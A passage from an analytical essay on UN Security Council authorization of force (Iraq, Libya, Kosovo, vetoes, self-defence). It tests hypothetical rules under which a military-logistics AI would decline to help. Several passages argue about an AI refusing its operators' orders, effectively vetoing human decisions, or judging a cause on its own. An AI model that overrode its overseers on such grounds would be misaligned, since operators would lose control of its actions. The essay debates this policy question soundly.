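The advice remained secret until 2005. The version the Guardian newspaper then printed, Goldsmith's *Full text* (2005), marks the words he had underlined. One of them was "explicit", in a sentence where he disagreed with lawyers who thought that explicit authorization was required.

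Lord Goldsmith's answer to Parliament on 17 March made the same argument as his advice of 7 March, but without the doubts. He now called it "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply, and stated without qualification that the authority to use force had revived.

The official Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 on what happened in between. Its chapter *Advice on the legal basis for military action* records Goldsmith's conclusion on 13 March that the "better view" was that the conditions for revival existed. The next day his office wrote to Blair's office that the legal case required strong evidence of Iraq's failure to cooperate. Blair's office replied on 15 March that the prime minister's unequivocal view was that Iraq had committed further material breaches. The inquiry could not establish the precise basis for that view.

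Under the British theory, only the Council could judge whether a breach was serious enough, but the prime minister, Tony Blair, made the final judgment. Earlier, on 14 March, the French president, Jacques Chirac, had asked Blair whether the inspectors or the Council would decide if Saddam Hussein had cooperated, and Blair "insisted that it must be the Security Council".

Some of the government's own lawyers did not accept the new position. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned on 18 March in a letter to Michael Wood, who had written the 1998 article on interpreting resolutions. In *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), she wrote that she could not agree that force was lawful "without a second Security Council resolution to revive the authorisation". She claimed there only that nobody had revived this authorization, not that an old authorization can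 never revive.

When the Foreign Office released Wilmshurst's letter in 2005, it cut a passage that Channel 4 News later obtained. In that passage, she wrote that her view matched the advice her office had given consistently before and after resolution 1441, and also what Goldsmith had led them to believe was his own view before 7 March. The government called her resignation "an honourable course" that same year, according to Hansard (2005), the official record of Parliament.

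### The Dutch and British inquiries

The Netherlands supported the invasion politically, and its government had to defend that choice for years. In 2009 it set up a committee under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch supreme court. Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* quotes the committee's January 2010 finding that the invasion "had no sound mandate under international law". The committee also found that resolution 1441 could not "reasonably be interpreted" as allowing individual states to use force without the Council's authorization.

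That finding undercut what *Forging International Order* (2012) calls the "corpus theory", which held that the Council's many resolutions on Iraq formed a single body of law. The Dutch government could then derive an authorization from them together, even though no single resolution authorized force in 2003. An AI could easily adopt the same theory, because it has to follow references from one resolution to another anyway. The Davids committee distinguished between collecting the parts of a permission that the Council had given and assembling a permission that it had not.

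The committee also thought it "to some extent disingenuous" for the Dutch government to reject regime change as a reason for war while supporting an invasion that was bound to produce it. The Irish Times' *Dutch backed an 'illegal' Iraq invasion, inquiry finds* reports that, according to the committee, the government knew international law did not support an intervention for regime change. Lawyers in the Dutch foreign ministry had questioned the invasion's legal basis in an internal memorandum of April 2003, which a newspaper uncovered six years later.

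The Chilcot inquiry was more cautious and expressed no view on whether the war was legal, saying that only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could settle that. But it found the way the government had decided that it had a legal basis "far from satisfactory". It also rejected Blair's claim to have been upholding the Council's authority, and concluded that Britain was undermining it because there was no majority on the Council for military action.

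No international court has ruled on the invasion. The Davids report is probably the closest to a neutral judgment, since the Dutch government that appointed the committee had backed the war, but the report was not legally binding and was published seven years after the invasion.

### An AI in London in March 2003

Suppose the British army had used an AI to schedule the tanks and fuel going to Kuwait, and the AI followed the authorization-only rule.

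Suppose first that the AI relied on its government's legal opinion. On 7 March it would have read that Britain had a reasonable case which a court might well reject. Its decision would then have depended on how strong a case somebody had chosen in advance to require. It would have declined if the war had to be "probably authorized", but helped if a respectable argument was enough. On 17 March it would have read the parliamentary answer and helped under either standard, although the Council had adopted nothing on the subject in those ten days.

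The operator could also have supplied only the short document, much as cabinet members received the parliamentary answer and never saw the long advice. And the AI might have made the problem worse. Part of the pressure on Goldsmith came from Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, who wanted a clear assurance that the war was lawful. An AI that won't move fuel without such an assurance gives a government's lawyers another reason to provide it.

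An AI that read the resolutions itself would have found an authorization to use force in Resolution 678 and no later text that expressly ended it. It would then have had to judge whether Resolution 687 had ended it by implication and whether Resolution 1441 had restored it. If its designers had told it to decline in doubtful cases, it would have declined, even though the House of Commons backed the war by 412 votes to 149 on 18 March. A restraint is meant to hold in such cases, which is also why a government might refuse to install one.

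Even this AI would have needed facts about Iraq as well as the texts. The inspectors' reports were public, but much of the government's evidence was secret intelligence. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction, which doesn't refute the legal case on its own, because Goldsmith's test was whether Iraq had cooperated, and a country without weapons can still obstruct inspectors. But an AI that accepted its government's claim that Iraq had weapons would have seen the failure to produce them as proof of obstruction.

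An AI that checked each operation against the stated purpose could not have answered the main question, whether the war was authorized, because it would have assumed that it was. Goldsmith advised that regime change "cannot be the objective", and that planners should bear this in mind when choosing targets. In his view, force could be used to remove Saddam only if that was a necessary and proportionate way to disarm Iraq. A purpose check would therefore have flagged President Bush's ultimatum of 17 March, which demanded that Saddam leave the country though no resolution had required it, and the first American strike three days later, which was an attempt to kill him.

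Under the condemnation rule, the AI would have helped throughout. The Iraq Inquiry's account shows how a government can avoid condemnation. Britain, the United States and Spain had tabled a draft resolution, and by 11 March the British ambassador thought it had "no chance" of adoption. Blair wanted no gap between the end of negotiations on the draft and the vote in Parliament, in case France or another member proposed its own text and won a majority. The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March without a vote. In the Council's debate two days later, most members said that peaceful means could still disarm Iraq, but speeches don't count under the condemnation rule, and the Council adopted nothing.

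### What the Council authorized in Libya

Resolution 1973, on Libya, takes far less work to interpret than the Iraq resolutions. The Council adopted it on 17 March 2011, as the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, approached the rebel city of Benghazi. Ten members voted in favour, including South Africa. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, and nobody voted against.

The Council acted under Chapter VII and authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack". It excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". It also demanded a ceasefire, banned flights over Libya and allowed states to enforce the ban. An AI checking this text for an authorization would easily find one.

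The Libya resolution was open to dispute because the Council left several questions unanswered. It did not specify whether civilians had to be in immediate danger or whether a possible future danger was enough. It did not limit protection to civilians whom Gaddafi threatened, so the wording applies equally to civilians whom the rebels threatened. It banned an occupation force but did not mention advisers or special forces, and it set no end date. It allowed protective measures "notwithstanding" a paragraph of the arms embargo it had imposed three weeks earlier, and governments disagreed about whether this let them arm the rebels.

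### From Benghazi to the fall of Gaddafi

French aircraft struck Gaddafi's vehicles outside Benghazi on 19 March. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March. In April Gaddafi accepted a ceasefire plan from the African Union, but the rebels rejected it because it left him in power.

That same month Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France, published a joint newspaper article. They wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO would have to continue its operations for as long as he remained in power. It is hard to see how both could be true for long, because if protection cannot end until Gaddafi goes, his departure has become a condition of success, whatever the official purpose is.

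Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels that spring, and in June France confirmed that it had dropped weapons to them. The rebels took Tripoli in August. NATO kept flying missions for two more months while the rebels besieged Sirte, Gaddafi's home town. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

NATO's defence was that it had attacked only forces and facilities that endangered civilians. Commanders used headquarters and communications networks to order tanks to shell towns, so an air force allowed to hit only the tanks could not have ended the shelling. On this view, the government fell because its army was the threat to civilians, and NATO had stayed within a broad permission. The argument is fairly convincing for the spring, when Gaddafi's troops were besieging the city of Misrata. It is much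 less convincing for October, when his troops were themselves under siege and losing.

Russia complained at the vote that the sponsors had not answered its questions about how they would enforce the resolution and what the limits would be. It later accused NATO of exceeding the mandate. China's ambassador told the Council in May that nobody should attempt regime change under the guise of protecting civilians. South Africa's objection carries extra weight because it had voted for the resolution. In June its president, Jacob Zuma, said that the coalition was abusing the resolution for regime change, political assassinations and foreign military occupation. The charge of regime change is defensible, but the charge of occupation is hard to sustain because no foreign army held Libyan territory.

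In November 2011 Brazil followed its complaint with a paper, *Responsibility while Protecting*, which called for better procedures for the Council to monitor how states interpret and carry out its resolutions. The Council had authorized force but had no regular way to check how governments were using that authorization.

In its 2016 report, *Libya*, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited intervention had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change" by the summer of 2011. Gaddafi's forces had retreated about forty miles from Benghazi on 20 March, and the committee observed that if the urgent aim was to protect the people of that city, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours. It also thought the British government had failed to test whether the threat to civilians was as great as Gaddafi's speeches implied. The committee was assessing policy,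 however, and did not find that the campaign was illegal.

### Checking each strike

An AI that relied on a British or French legal opinion would have helped throughout the Libyan campaign, because both governments maintained to the end that they were acting within the mandate. An AI that only asked whether an authorization existed would also have helped, with better reason. An AI that compared each request with the purpose in resolution 1973 is a more interesting case. Its answers below are constructed for this analysis.

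| Request | On NATO's broad reading | On a narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| March: hit tanks advancing on Benghazi | Help | Help |
| Spring: hit a headquarters in Tripoli | Help | Help only with evidence that it directs attacks on civilians |
| June: drop rifles to rebels | Help, if the rebels are defending towns | Decline, unless the AI reads "notwithstanding" as lifting the embargo |
| September: hit government troops inside besieged Sirte | Help | Probably decline, since the siege itself endangers the civilians there |
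| October: hit an armed convoy leaving Sirte | Help, because armed men may attack civilians elsewhere | Decline without signs of a coming attack |

On the broad reading, the AI approves every strike, and together the strikes bring down a government, which the Council never authorized. The AI could miss this because a staff officer submits one target at a time, with some evidence that it threatens civilians, and the AI assesses only that target. It would need a second check, perhaps once a month, on whether the campaign as a whole still served its purpose. It could ask whether the threatened civilians were now safe, or whether the government had refused a ceasefire that would have made them safe. The African Union's plan in April would have been an obvious time for this check.

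The narrow reading can also do harm. If a headquarters is directing the shelling of a town, but the proof is an intercepted phone call that operators won't share with the AI, people in the town could die while it waits for evidence. The Council chose the word "necessary", and deciding what is necessary during a war takes military as well as legal judgment.

### How the permission ended

On 27 October 2011, a week after Gaddafi's death, the Council voted unanimously in resolution 2016 to end both the flight ban and its authorization to use force in Libya at 23:59 Libyan time on 31 October. The end time was unambiguous, so any AI with access to the text could have stopped assisting at that minute.

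Resolution 1973, which authorized force in Libya, had no end date. Only another resolution could end the authorization, and Britain, France and the United States could each have vetoed one. If all the other Council members had decided in June 2011 that NATO had gone too far, the authorization would still have continued. The veto, which usually makes an authorization hard to obtain, also makes one without an end date hard to withdraw when a permanent member wants to keep it.

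A designer could deal with this by having the AI treat any authorization without an end date as expired after a year, unless the Council renews it. The Libyan campaign would have fitted within that limit. The authorization against Iraq, which was also open-ended, would have lapsed more than a decade before the invasion, so the AI could have declined in 2003 without assessing the revival argument. The drawback is that the AI would sometimes be stricter than the law. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, the Council recommended that states help defend South Korea and set no end date. A year later the war was still going on, and the Soviet Union had returned to the Council and could have vetoed a renewal.

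## When a veto prevents any authorization: Kosovo 1999 and the deadlock since

The governments that attacked Iraq and Libya could at least cite a resolution in which the Security Council had once authorized force, but NATO had none when it began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. NATO wanted to stop Yugoslav forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, and it didn't ask the Council to authorize force because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto the request. An AI under the authorization-only rule would have declined to help, as it would with a war to seize territory.

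### How a draft fails

Under Article 27 of the Charter, the Council can make a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting, with any nine votes, and no member can veto it. Every other decision, including an authorization of force, requires nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (quoted in Security Council Report's *The Veto*).

Taken literally, those words would mean that an abstention also blocks a resolution, but the Council has long read them more loosely, and the International Court of Justice accepted that reading in 1971. An AI that insisted on the literal text would have to reject the authorizations for Kuwait and Libya, because China abstained on both.

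When members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they vote on that first. A permanent member can use its veto to have the question treated as substantive, then veto the draft itself. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the "double veto".

A draft that gets fewer than nine votes in favour fails without any veto, even if a permanent member votes against it. This happened on 30 October 2026, when the Council was deciding the future of the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975. Russia vetoed an American draft, and a Russian draft then failed with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States didn't need its veto (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The American draft would have extended the mission by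 six months and the Russian one by a year. Because both failed, the mission's mandate ran out the next day.

Sponsors often sound out other members on a draft, learn that a permanent member will block it, and drop or weaken it before a vote. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) calls this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto and explains that it is hard to document because a written record exists only if the sponsors circulate the draft as a Council document, which they usually do only when they expect to win. An AI that searches the Council's records may therefore be unable to tell whether a permanent member blocked an authorization or no member ever considered one.

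### How often members use the veto

The UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library keeps a list of vetoed drafts and who blocked them, but the list has no totals. The totals below come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a count on a website about Council procedure. The figures for the years before 1990 were calculated by subtraction.

| Permanent member | Before 1990 | 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total |
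|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |

These totals are out of date. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the two countries vetoed an American draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran in September 2026. Russia's Western Sahara veto followed in October. Other counts differ by a few. The Council on Foreign Relations gives 162 vetoes for Russia and 95 for the United States as of August 2026.

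Many vetoes had nothing to do with war. The Soviet Union cast 51 to keep countries out of the UN. The recent rise in vetoes is more relevant here. Security Council Report counts ten vetoed drafts in the 1990s, the fewest in any decade, but 37 between 2015 and 2024. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria alone, ten of them with China.

The Kosovo crisis therefore fell in the decade with the fewest vetoes, and the UN's list shows none on Kosovo in 1998 or 1999. The closest entry is China's veto of 25 February 1999, which blocked an extension of the UN force guarding neighbouring Macedonia's borders. China said Macedonia no longer needed the force, but other governments noted that Macedonia had recognised Taiwan four weeks earlier.

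### Three resolutions and no permission

About nine in ten people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians, and the Kosovo Liberation Army, an armed group, was fighting for independence from Serbia, the larger of Yugoslavia's two republics. In 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces responded by attacking villages and driving out civilians. The Council adopted three resolutions under Chapter VII that year. China abstained on all three, and Russia abstained on the third after voting for the first two.

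| Resolution | What the Council did | Words closest to a permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1160, 31 March 1998 | Banned arms sales to Yugoslavia | Without progress, "the consideration of additional measures" |
| 1199, 23 September 1998 | Found a threat to peace in the region; demanded a ceasefire and the withdrawal of units used against civilians | If Yugoslavia did not comply, "to consider further action" |
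| 1203, 24 October 1998 | Endorsed agreements that let observers into Kosovo and NATO aircraft over it | In an emergency, "action may be needed" to keep the observers safe |

An AI working for a NATO air force in 1999 would have found it much easier to tell whether the Council had authorized force than one in London in March 2003. In its first two resolutions on Kosovo, the Council promised only to consider doing more. The third needs slightly more care, because a hurried reader could mistake "action may be needed" for permission. But the Council had tied those words to the safety of observers, who left Kosovo on 20 March 1999, four days before the bombing began.

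The speeches would have confused the AI more than the texts. After the vote on resolution 1203, the American representative said that NATO retained the authority to use force. China's representative said that the resolution did not authorize the use or threat of force, which was correct on the wording of the text.

Few NATO governments claimed that the Security Council had authorized the bombing once it started. Britain called the bombing an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Belgium went furthest, telling the International Court of Justice in May 1999 that the three resolutions supported the operation. But it also relied on a right of humanitarian intervention, meaning a right to use force to rescue another state's people from their own government. Belgium wouldn't have needed that argument if the resolutions had authorized the war.

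The authorization-only rule would have barred the AI from assisting at any point in the 78 days of bombing. The authorization-or-self-defence rule would have done the same, because Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member and NATO didn't claim that it had. The AI would have helped only under the condemnation rule.

If the Yugoslav army had owned the AI, none of the three rules would have required Council authorization before it planned the clearance of Albanian villages. The rules cover force against another state or on its territory, and Kosovo was part of Yugoslavia. A restraint based on the law on resort to force would have restricted the states trying to stop the expulsions but not the expulsions themselves. A designer who wants to cover both needs a separate restraint based on humanitarian law and human rights.

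### The vote of 26 March 1999

Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Council to condemn it. The draft, which Belarus and India co-sponsored, described NATO's attack as a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanded that it stop at once. China, Namibia and Russia voted in favour. The other twelve members voted against, including the United States, Britain and France. Their three votes were not technically vetoes, because the draft received only three of the nine votes it needed to pass.

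Supporters of NATO have relied heavily on this result. Only five of the twelve governments that voted no belonged to NATO. The other seven were Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia, and they could have abstained without harming the alliance. If these seven had thought they were watching an act of aggression, it is hard to see why they all voted against saying so. Slovenia's ambassador also argued on legal grounds that the Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive.

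The Council can authorize something only with nine votes in favour. A failed draft leaves the law unchanged, so NATO still had no authorization on 27 March. If a failed condemnation counted as permission, a permanent member could start a war, veto the draft condemning it, and then claim the war was authorized. NATO's supporters can correctly reply that this draft would have failed without a veto, which makes the vote fairly strong evidence that many governments tolerated the war. But the twelve votes against don't show whether a member thought the war lawful, thought it unlawful but Yugoslavia worse, or objected that the draft didn't condemn what Yugoslavia was doing in Kosovo.

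An AI following the condemnation rule would not have had to separate them. It would have continued planning air strikes because the draft resolution condemning them had failed.

### Did resolution 1244 approve the war afterwards?

Yugoslavia accepted terms in early June. On 10 June NATO suspended its bombing, and the Council adopted resolution 1244 with fourteen votes in favour and China abstaining. The resolution authorized an international force "with all necessary means" and "substantial NATO participation", alongside the UN administration of Kosovo.

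Louis Henkin, an American scholar of international law, argued later in 1999 that the Council had effectively ratified the war by this vote. His argument has some force, because the Council took over the settlement that the bombing had produced, sent the alliance that had done the bombing to enforce it, and required Yugoslavia to accept the result. The Council would not normally give that role to an alliance it thought had acted illegally. Russia, which had called the war a flagrant violation in March, voted in favour.

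Liberia is also a precedent for approval after the event. West African states sent troops into its civil war in 1990 without asking the Council. In resolution 788 of 1992, the Council at least praised the operation itself, commending the states for their efforts to restore peace.

Resolution 1244 contains no such praise for the bombing. The International Court of Justice compared resolutions to see what the Council had left out, and the same method counts against Henkin here. The authorization covers what the new force would do from June onwards. Russia and China also had a reason to vote for the resolution or let it pass without approving of the war, because by June the alternatives were more bombing or a NATO occupation of Kosovo with no UN role. Governments often cooperate with the results of wars they opposed. In 2003, for example, the Council recognised the American and British occupation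 of Iraq in resolution 1483, and very few people think that this made the invasion lawful.

The better view is that resolution 1244 authorized the peacekeeping force and did not change the legality of the bombing. Even if Henkin was right, his theory wouldn't have helped an AI that had to answer a request on 24 March, eleven weeks before the vote. To assist, the AI would have had to rely on a prediction that the Council would later forgive the war. That prediction would mostly have come from the government starting the war, since such governments usually expect to win and to be forgiven.

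The rule would also have had an odd result on 10 June, when the Council authorized an international security force in Kosovo. An AI that had refused for eleven weeks to help NATO aircraft attack Yugoslav troops could then have helped NATO troops replace them, under a settlement that existed only because NATO had used force without the authorization the rule requires.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

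The best-known verdict on the war came from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, initiated by Sweden's prime minister and chaired by Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a Swedish politician. In *The Kosovo Report* (2000), the commission found the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it beforehand. The commission thought it justified because diplomatic options had run out and because the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

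The commission acknowledged how badly the campaign had gone for the people it was meant to protect. It estimated that about 10,000 people died, most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces, and that some 863,000 fled or were driven out of Kosovo. Most of the deaths and displacement came after the bombing started. The commission concluded that NATO had not provoked the attacks on civilians but had created an environment in which Yugoslavia could carry them out. Those figures are relevant whenever someone cites Kosovo as the obvious case of a good war that a veto prevented the Council from authorizing.

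Two prominent lawyers had already argued about the legality of NATO's intervention in the *European Journal of International Law* in 1999. Bruno Simma, a German professor who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote before the bombing began. He concluded that NATO's threats of October 1998 breached the Charter, although only "a thin red line" separated them from legality. Simma accepted that governments may feel they have to act outside the law in a terrible case. He worried about repetition, but thought the ban on force could survive such breaches if they stayed rare and nobody built a doctrine on them.

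Antonio Cassese, an Italian lawyer and the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, agreed that NATO had broken the law but doubted that the case would stay isolated. He thought it might start a new rule, and he proposed strict conditions for one. These included large-scale crimes against humanity, a Council paralysed by disagreement or a veto, and no remaining peaceful option. A group of states, not a single dominant power, would have to act, with most UN members supporting the action or at least not opposing it, and they could use force only to stop the atrocities. In a second article that year, Cassese examined what governments had said and found that no such rule existed yet.

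In *Just War or Just Peace?* (2001), Simon Chesterman found no right of humanitarian intervention in the Charter or in customary law, and he thought inventing one would do more harm than good. In his view, governments usually fail to intervene because they don't want to, and seldom out of respect for the law, so a looser law would mostly help states that want a pretext.

Other governments' reactions support Chesterman more than Cassese. In April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that by then had 133 members, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention". At the UN's 2005 summit, world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide and other mass crimes, but according to Security Council Report, they agreed to take collective action "through the Security Council". They made no exception for cases like Kosovo, although that intervention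 had taken place six years earlier.

Simma's argument is a particular problem for anyone who wants to give an AI a Kosovo exception. He could tolerate the breach because it was a single decision by people who knew they were breaking the law and would have to defend it. An exception in software would be the standing policy he feared, because it would apply whenever its conditions were met, in every copy of the system. Anyone who agrees with him should want the AI to decline and leave the decision to break the law to ministers.

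Cassese's conditions look easier for an engineer to specify. But an AI would need evidence of the atrocities and of the failed diplomacy, and much of it would come from the government asking for help. The evidence of other states' opposition is the most public, but NATO's case for having met that condition is shaky, and no vote of all UN members ever tested it.

### The Strait of Hormuz, April 2026

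The most recent attempt to get something like an authorization past the veto came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. Bahrain, then an elected member of the Council, worked with the other Gulf monarchies and Jordan to draft a resolution on reopening the strait.

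The Gulf states wanted the Council to permit force to protect shipping, according to Agence France-Presse (2026). Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, report that the sponsors repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that China and Russia would abstain. By the final version, they had removed any explicit authorization of force. The remaining text, quoted in Iran International's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Hormuz shipping security* (2026), "strongly encourages" interested states to coordinate efforts, "defensive in nature", to keep the strait safe, which could include escorting merchant ships.

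On 7 April, eleven members voted for this text, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. The Gulf states therefore faced both kinds of veto on one draft, since the threat of a veto had already led to the removal of its permission for force.

Xinhua's *UN Security Council's actions must not grant license to use of force* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected after the vote that the draft ignored the root causes of the conflict, which he blamed on American and Israeli strikes that the Council had never authorized. He also objected that the draft called the situation a threat to international peace and mentioned armed escorts, wording he called "highly susceptible to misinterpretation or even abuse". The Council, he said, "must not provide the legal veneer for unauthorized military operations". Russia's ambassador complained that the draft presented Iran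 as the only source of tension and left out the attacks on Iran, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

China had other interests, including its relations with Iran, so this may not be the whole explanation. The Lowy Institute also points out that the Council is the only global security body where China has equal standing with the United States, so obstructing it, as this veto did, makes China's own seat less valuable.

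Anyone designing an AI around these texts should still take the stated reason seriously. Under the reading procedure set out earlier, "strongly encourages" is an appeal, so an AI following the authorization-only rule would probably not have treated the draft as permission for force, even if the Council had adopted it unanimously. But China was worried about how people would read it. It had seen the United States and Britain cite a 1990 resolution as authorization for invading Iraq in 2003, and NATO stretch the protection of Libyan civilians until Gaddafi fell. In October 2011, Russia likewise told the Council that members could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience, and it joined China in vetoing a draft on Syria that went no further than the possibility of sanctions.

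Generous readings of one mandate therefore make the next mandate harder to get. In principle, a strict AI could help a little. If the navies that wanted to use the Hormuz text had depended on systems that refused to assist with any force it did not expressly permit, Fu would have had less reason to fear abuse. But he would have needed to verify that the systems worked this way and that the navies could not switch them off, and no government gives another that kind of access to its military software.

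### Forbidden, or merely blocked

The Council may fail to authorize force because its members judged the force to be wrong, or because one or two members blocked what most would have allowed. The moral difference is large. In the second case, a population may go without rescue only because one government has a quarrel over Taiwan or is friendly with the people doing the killing.

The authorization-only rule treats these cases identically because it depends only on whether a resolution exists. Iraq in 2003 is reasonably close to the first case, because the sponsors of the last draft couldn't find nine votes, so a majority had declined to support the war regardless of any veto. Kosovo looks closer to the second. An AI under this rule would have declined both times and told its operator each time that it had found no authorization.

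An exception for drafts that authorize force, get nine votes and fail only because of a veto would not have let the AI help in Kosovo, because nobody tabled such a draft. One might not have got nine votes anyway, since it is much easier to refuse to condemn an ally's war than to vote to start it. In the Hormuz case, the draft that got eleven votes no longer authorized force, so we can't tell from that vote how many members would have supported force.

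The repair would give governments a reason to bring drafts to a vote even when they expected to lose, which would at least leave a record. But it would also have the AI ignore the Charter's voting rule whenever the rule prevented authorization. Even Goldsmith wouldn't go that far in 2003, and states have made promises since then but haven't changed the law. In 2015, France and Mexico launched a proposal for the permanent members to hold back their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report counts 107 states that support it, and 130 support a separate code of conduct. Among the permanent members, only France supports the proposal and only France and Britain support the code, and neither country has cast a veto since 1989.

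Defenders of the authorization-only rule reply that it is supposed to bar assistance when a veto blocks authorization. Consulting the Council is meant to stop a government from going to war with its AI's help on its own judgment that the cause is good. If the AI starts asking whether a veto was justified, it has to rely on someone's judgment of the cause, and the most readily available is the operator's. A government pretending to rescue people will submit the same request, with the same photographs of burnt villages, as one that is actually rescuing them.

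When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, it said that Georgia was committing genocide in the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Thirteen months later, a European Union fact-finding mission found that the genocide claim had no legal foundation and no factual evidence behind it. An AI that waited for Council authorization would have declined to help with the invasion. With a humanitarian exception, it would have helped if it trusted Russia's account, and the mission's finding would have come too late to change that.

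Defenders of the test can add that an AI's refusal to help doesn't forbid the war. NATO fought in 1999 without any such AI, and ministers who are sure enough of their cause can order people to do the work and take responsibility for it. This is a good argument as long as people can still do the work, but it gets weaker as armed forces hand over more of their planning and supply to software. An air force that has forgotten how to schedule its own tankers can't easily overrule the system that does it. The AI's refusal would then amount to a veto, and in an emergency like Kosovo it could last for weeks while people were being killed.

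## Self-defence, which needs no authorization

A state under armed attack has the right to fight back at once without asking the Security Council, and no permanent member can veto its defence. NATO could not claim this right in 1999, because Yugoslavia had attacked none of its members. A restraint on AI that ignored the right would be hard to justify. But governments that start wars nearly always claim to be acting in self-defence. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, writes that few provisions of international law are "so settled in principle and so contested in application" as Article 51 of the UN Charter.

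### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 is only two sentences long, but an AI would have to check several things in it.

The Charter preserves the right of self-defence rather than granting it. Under Article 51, nothing in the Charter "shall impair the inherent right" of a state to defend itself or another state. The International Court of Justice relied on the word "inherent" in 1986, when it held that the right also exists in customary law. An AI therefore won't find a document that grants a state permission to defend itself.

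The right of self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". Whether such an attack has occurred is a question of fact, and most of the disputes are about that question.

The right of self-defence lasts "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". Nobody has settled who decides whether the Council's measures are enough. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the Council demanded an end to hostilities and an Argentine withdrawal. Argentina stayed, so Britain argued that the measure had not worked and that its right continued. In June, as British troops closed in on the islands' capital, Britain vetoed a draft resolution that called for a ceasefire. A defender with a veto can therefore prevent the Council from ending its right of self-defence indefinitely.

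The defending state must also report its measures to the Council "immediately".

Customary law adds two further conditions, necessity and proportionality. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) describes force as necessary if the victim has no reasonable alternative, and as proportionate if its manner and effects fit the purpose of defending against the attack. The defender's force therefore need not match the attacker's.

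### What counts as an armed attack

Most of the law on this question comes from three judgments of the International Court of Justice, and in each the state that pleaded self-defence failed to establish it.

The Nicaragua case, decided in 1986, arose after the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined Nicaraguan harbours. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbouring countries, where Nicaragua was supporting rebels. The Court held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks, and that a frontier incident is not one. A state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands to carry it out or by being substantially involved in their attacks. But supplying rebels with weapons or logistics is not enough, as Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation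 Epic Fury and International Law"* explains.

A state can therefore suffer illegal force without gaining the right to respond with force. The United States does not accept this. Roscini notes that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack, so an AI built to follow American doctrine would recognise a right of self-defence more often than one built to follow the Court's.

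The Oil Platforms case, decided in 2003, concerned Iranian platforms in the Gulf that the United States destroyed in 1987 and 1988. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine that nearly sank the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. The Court put the burden of proof on the United States and found its evidence insufficient for both incidents, though the evidence about the mine was highly suggestive. The Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. It also held that necessity is an objective test that leaves no discretion to the government using force, which is a problem for any AI told to trust that government's judgment.

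In the Armed Activities case of 2005, Uganda defended its 1998 invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a response to attacks by rebels based there. The Court found no proof that Congo was responsible for those attacks. It also said that seizing towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate to cross-border raids, and that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect its perceived security interests.

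The judgments also show that reporting to the Security Council proves little about whether a claim of self-defence is valid. In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated the lack of a report as a sign that the United States may not have believed its own claim, and in 2005 it noted that Uganda had not sent one. Neither government lost for that reason alone. When the United States did report its strikes on the oil platforms, its claim still failed.

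### Why Ukraine needed no resolution

When Russian forces crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Ukraine could lawfully fire on them immediately. An AI under the authorization-only rule would have refused to help, and would have kept refusing because Russia could veto any authorization. The next day, Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning the invasion. If Russia's army had no such AI, the rule would have weakened only Ukraine.

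A more cooperative Council would not fix this. Its members were unusually united over Kuwait in 1990, yet an AI that required authorization could not have helped Kuwait defend itself until resolution 678 permitted force, more than five months after the invasion.

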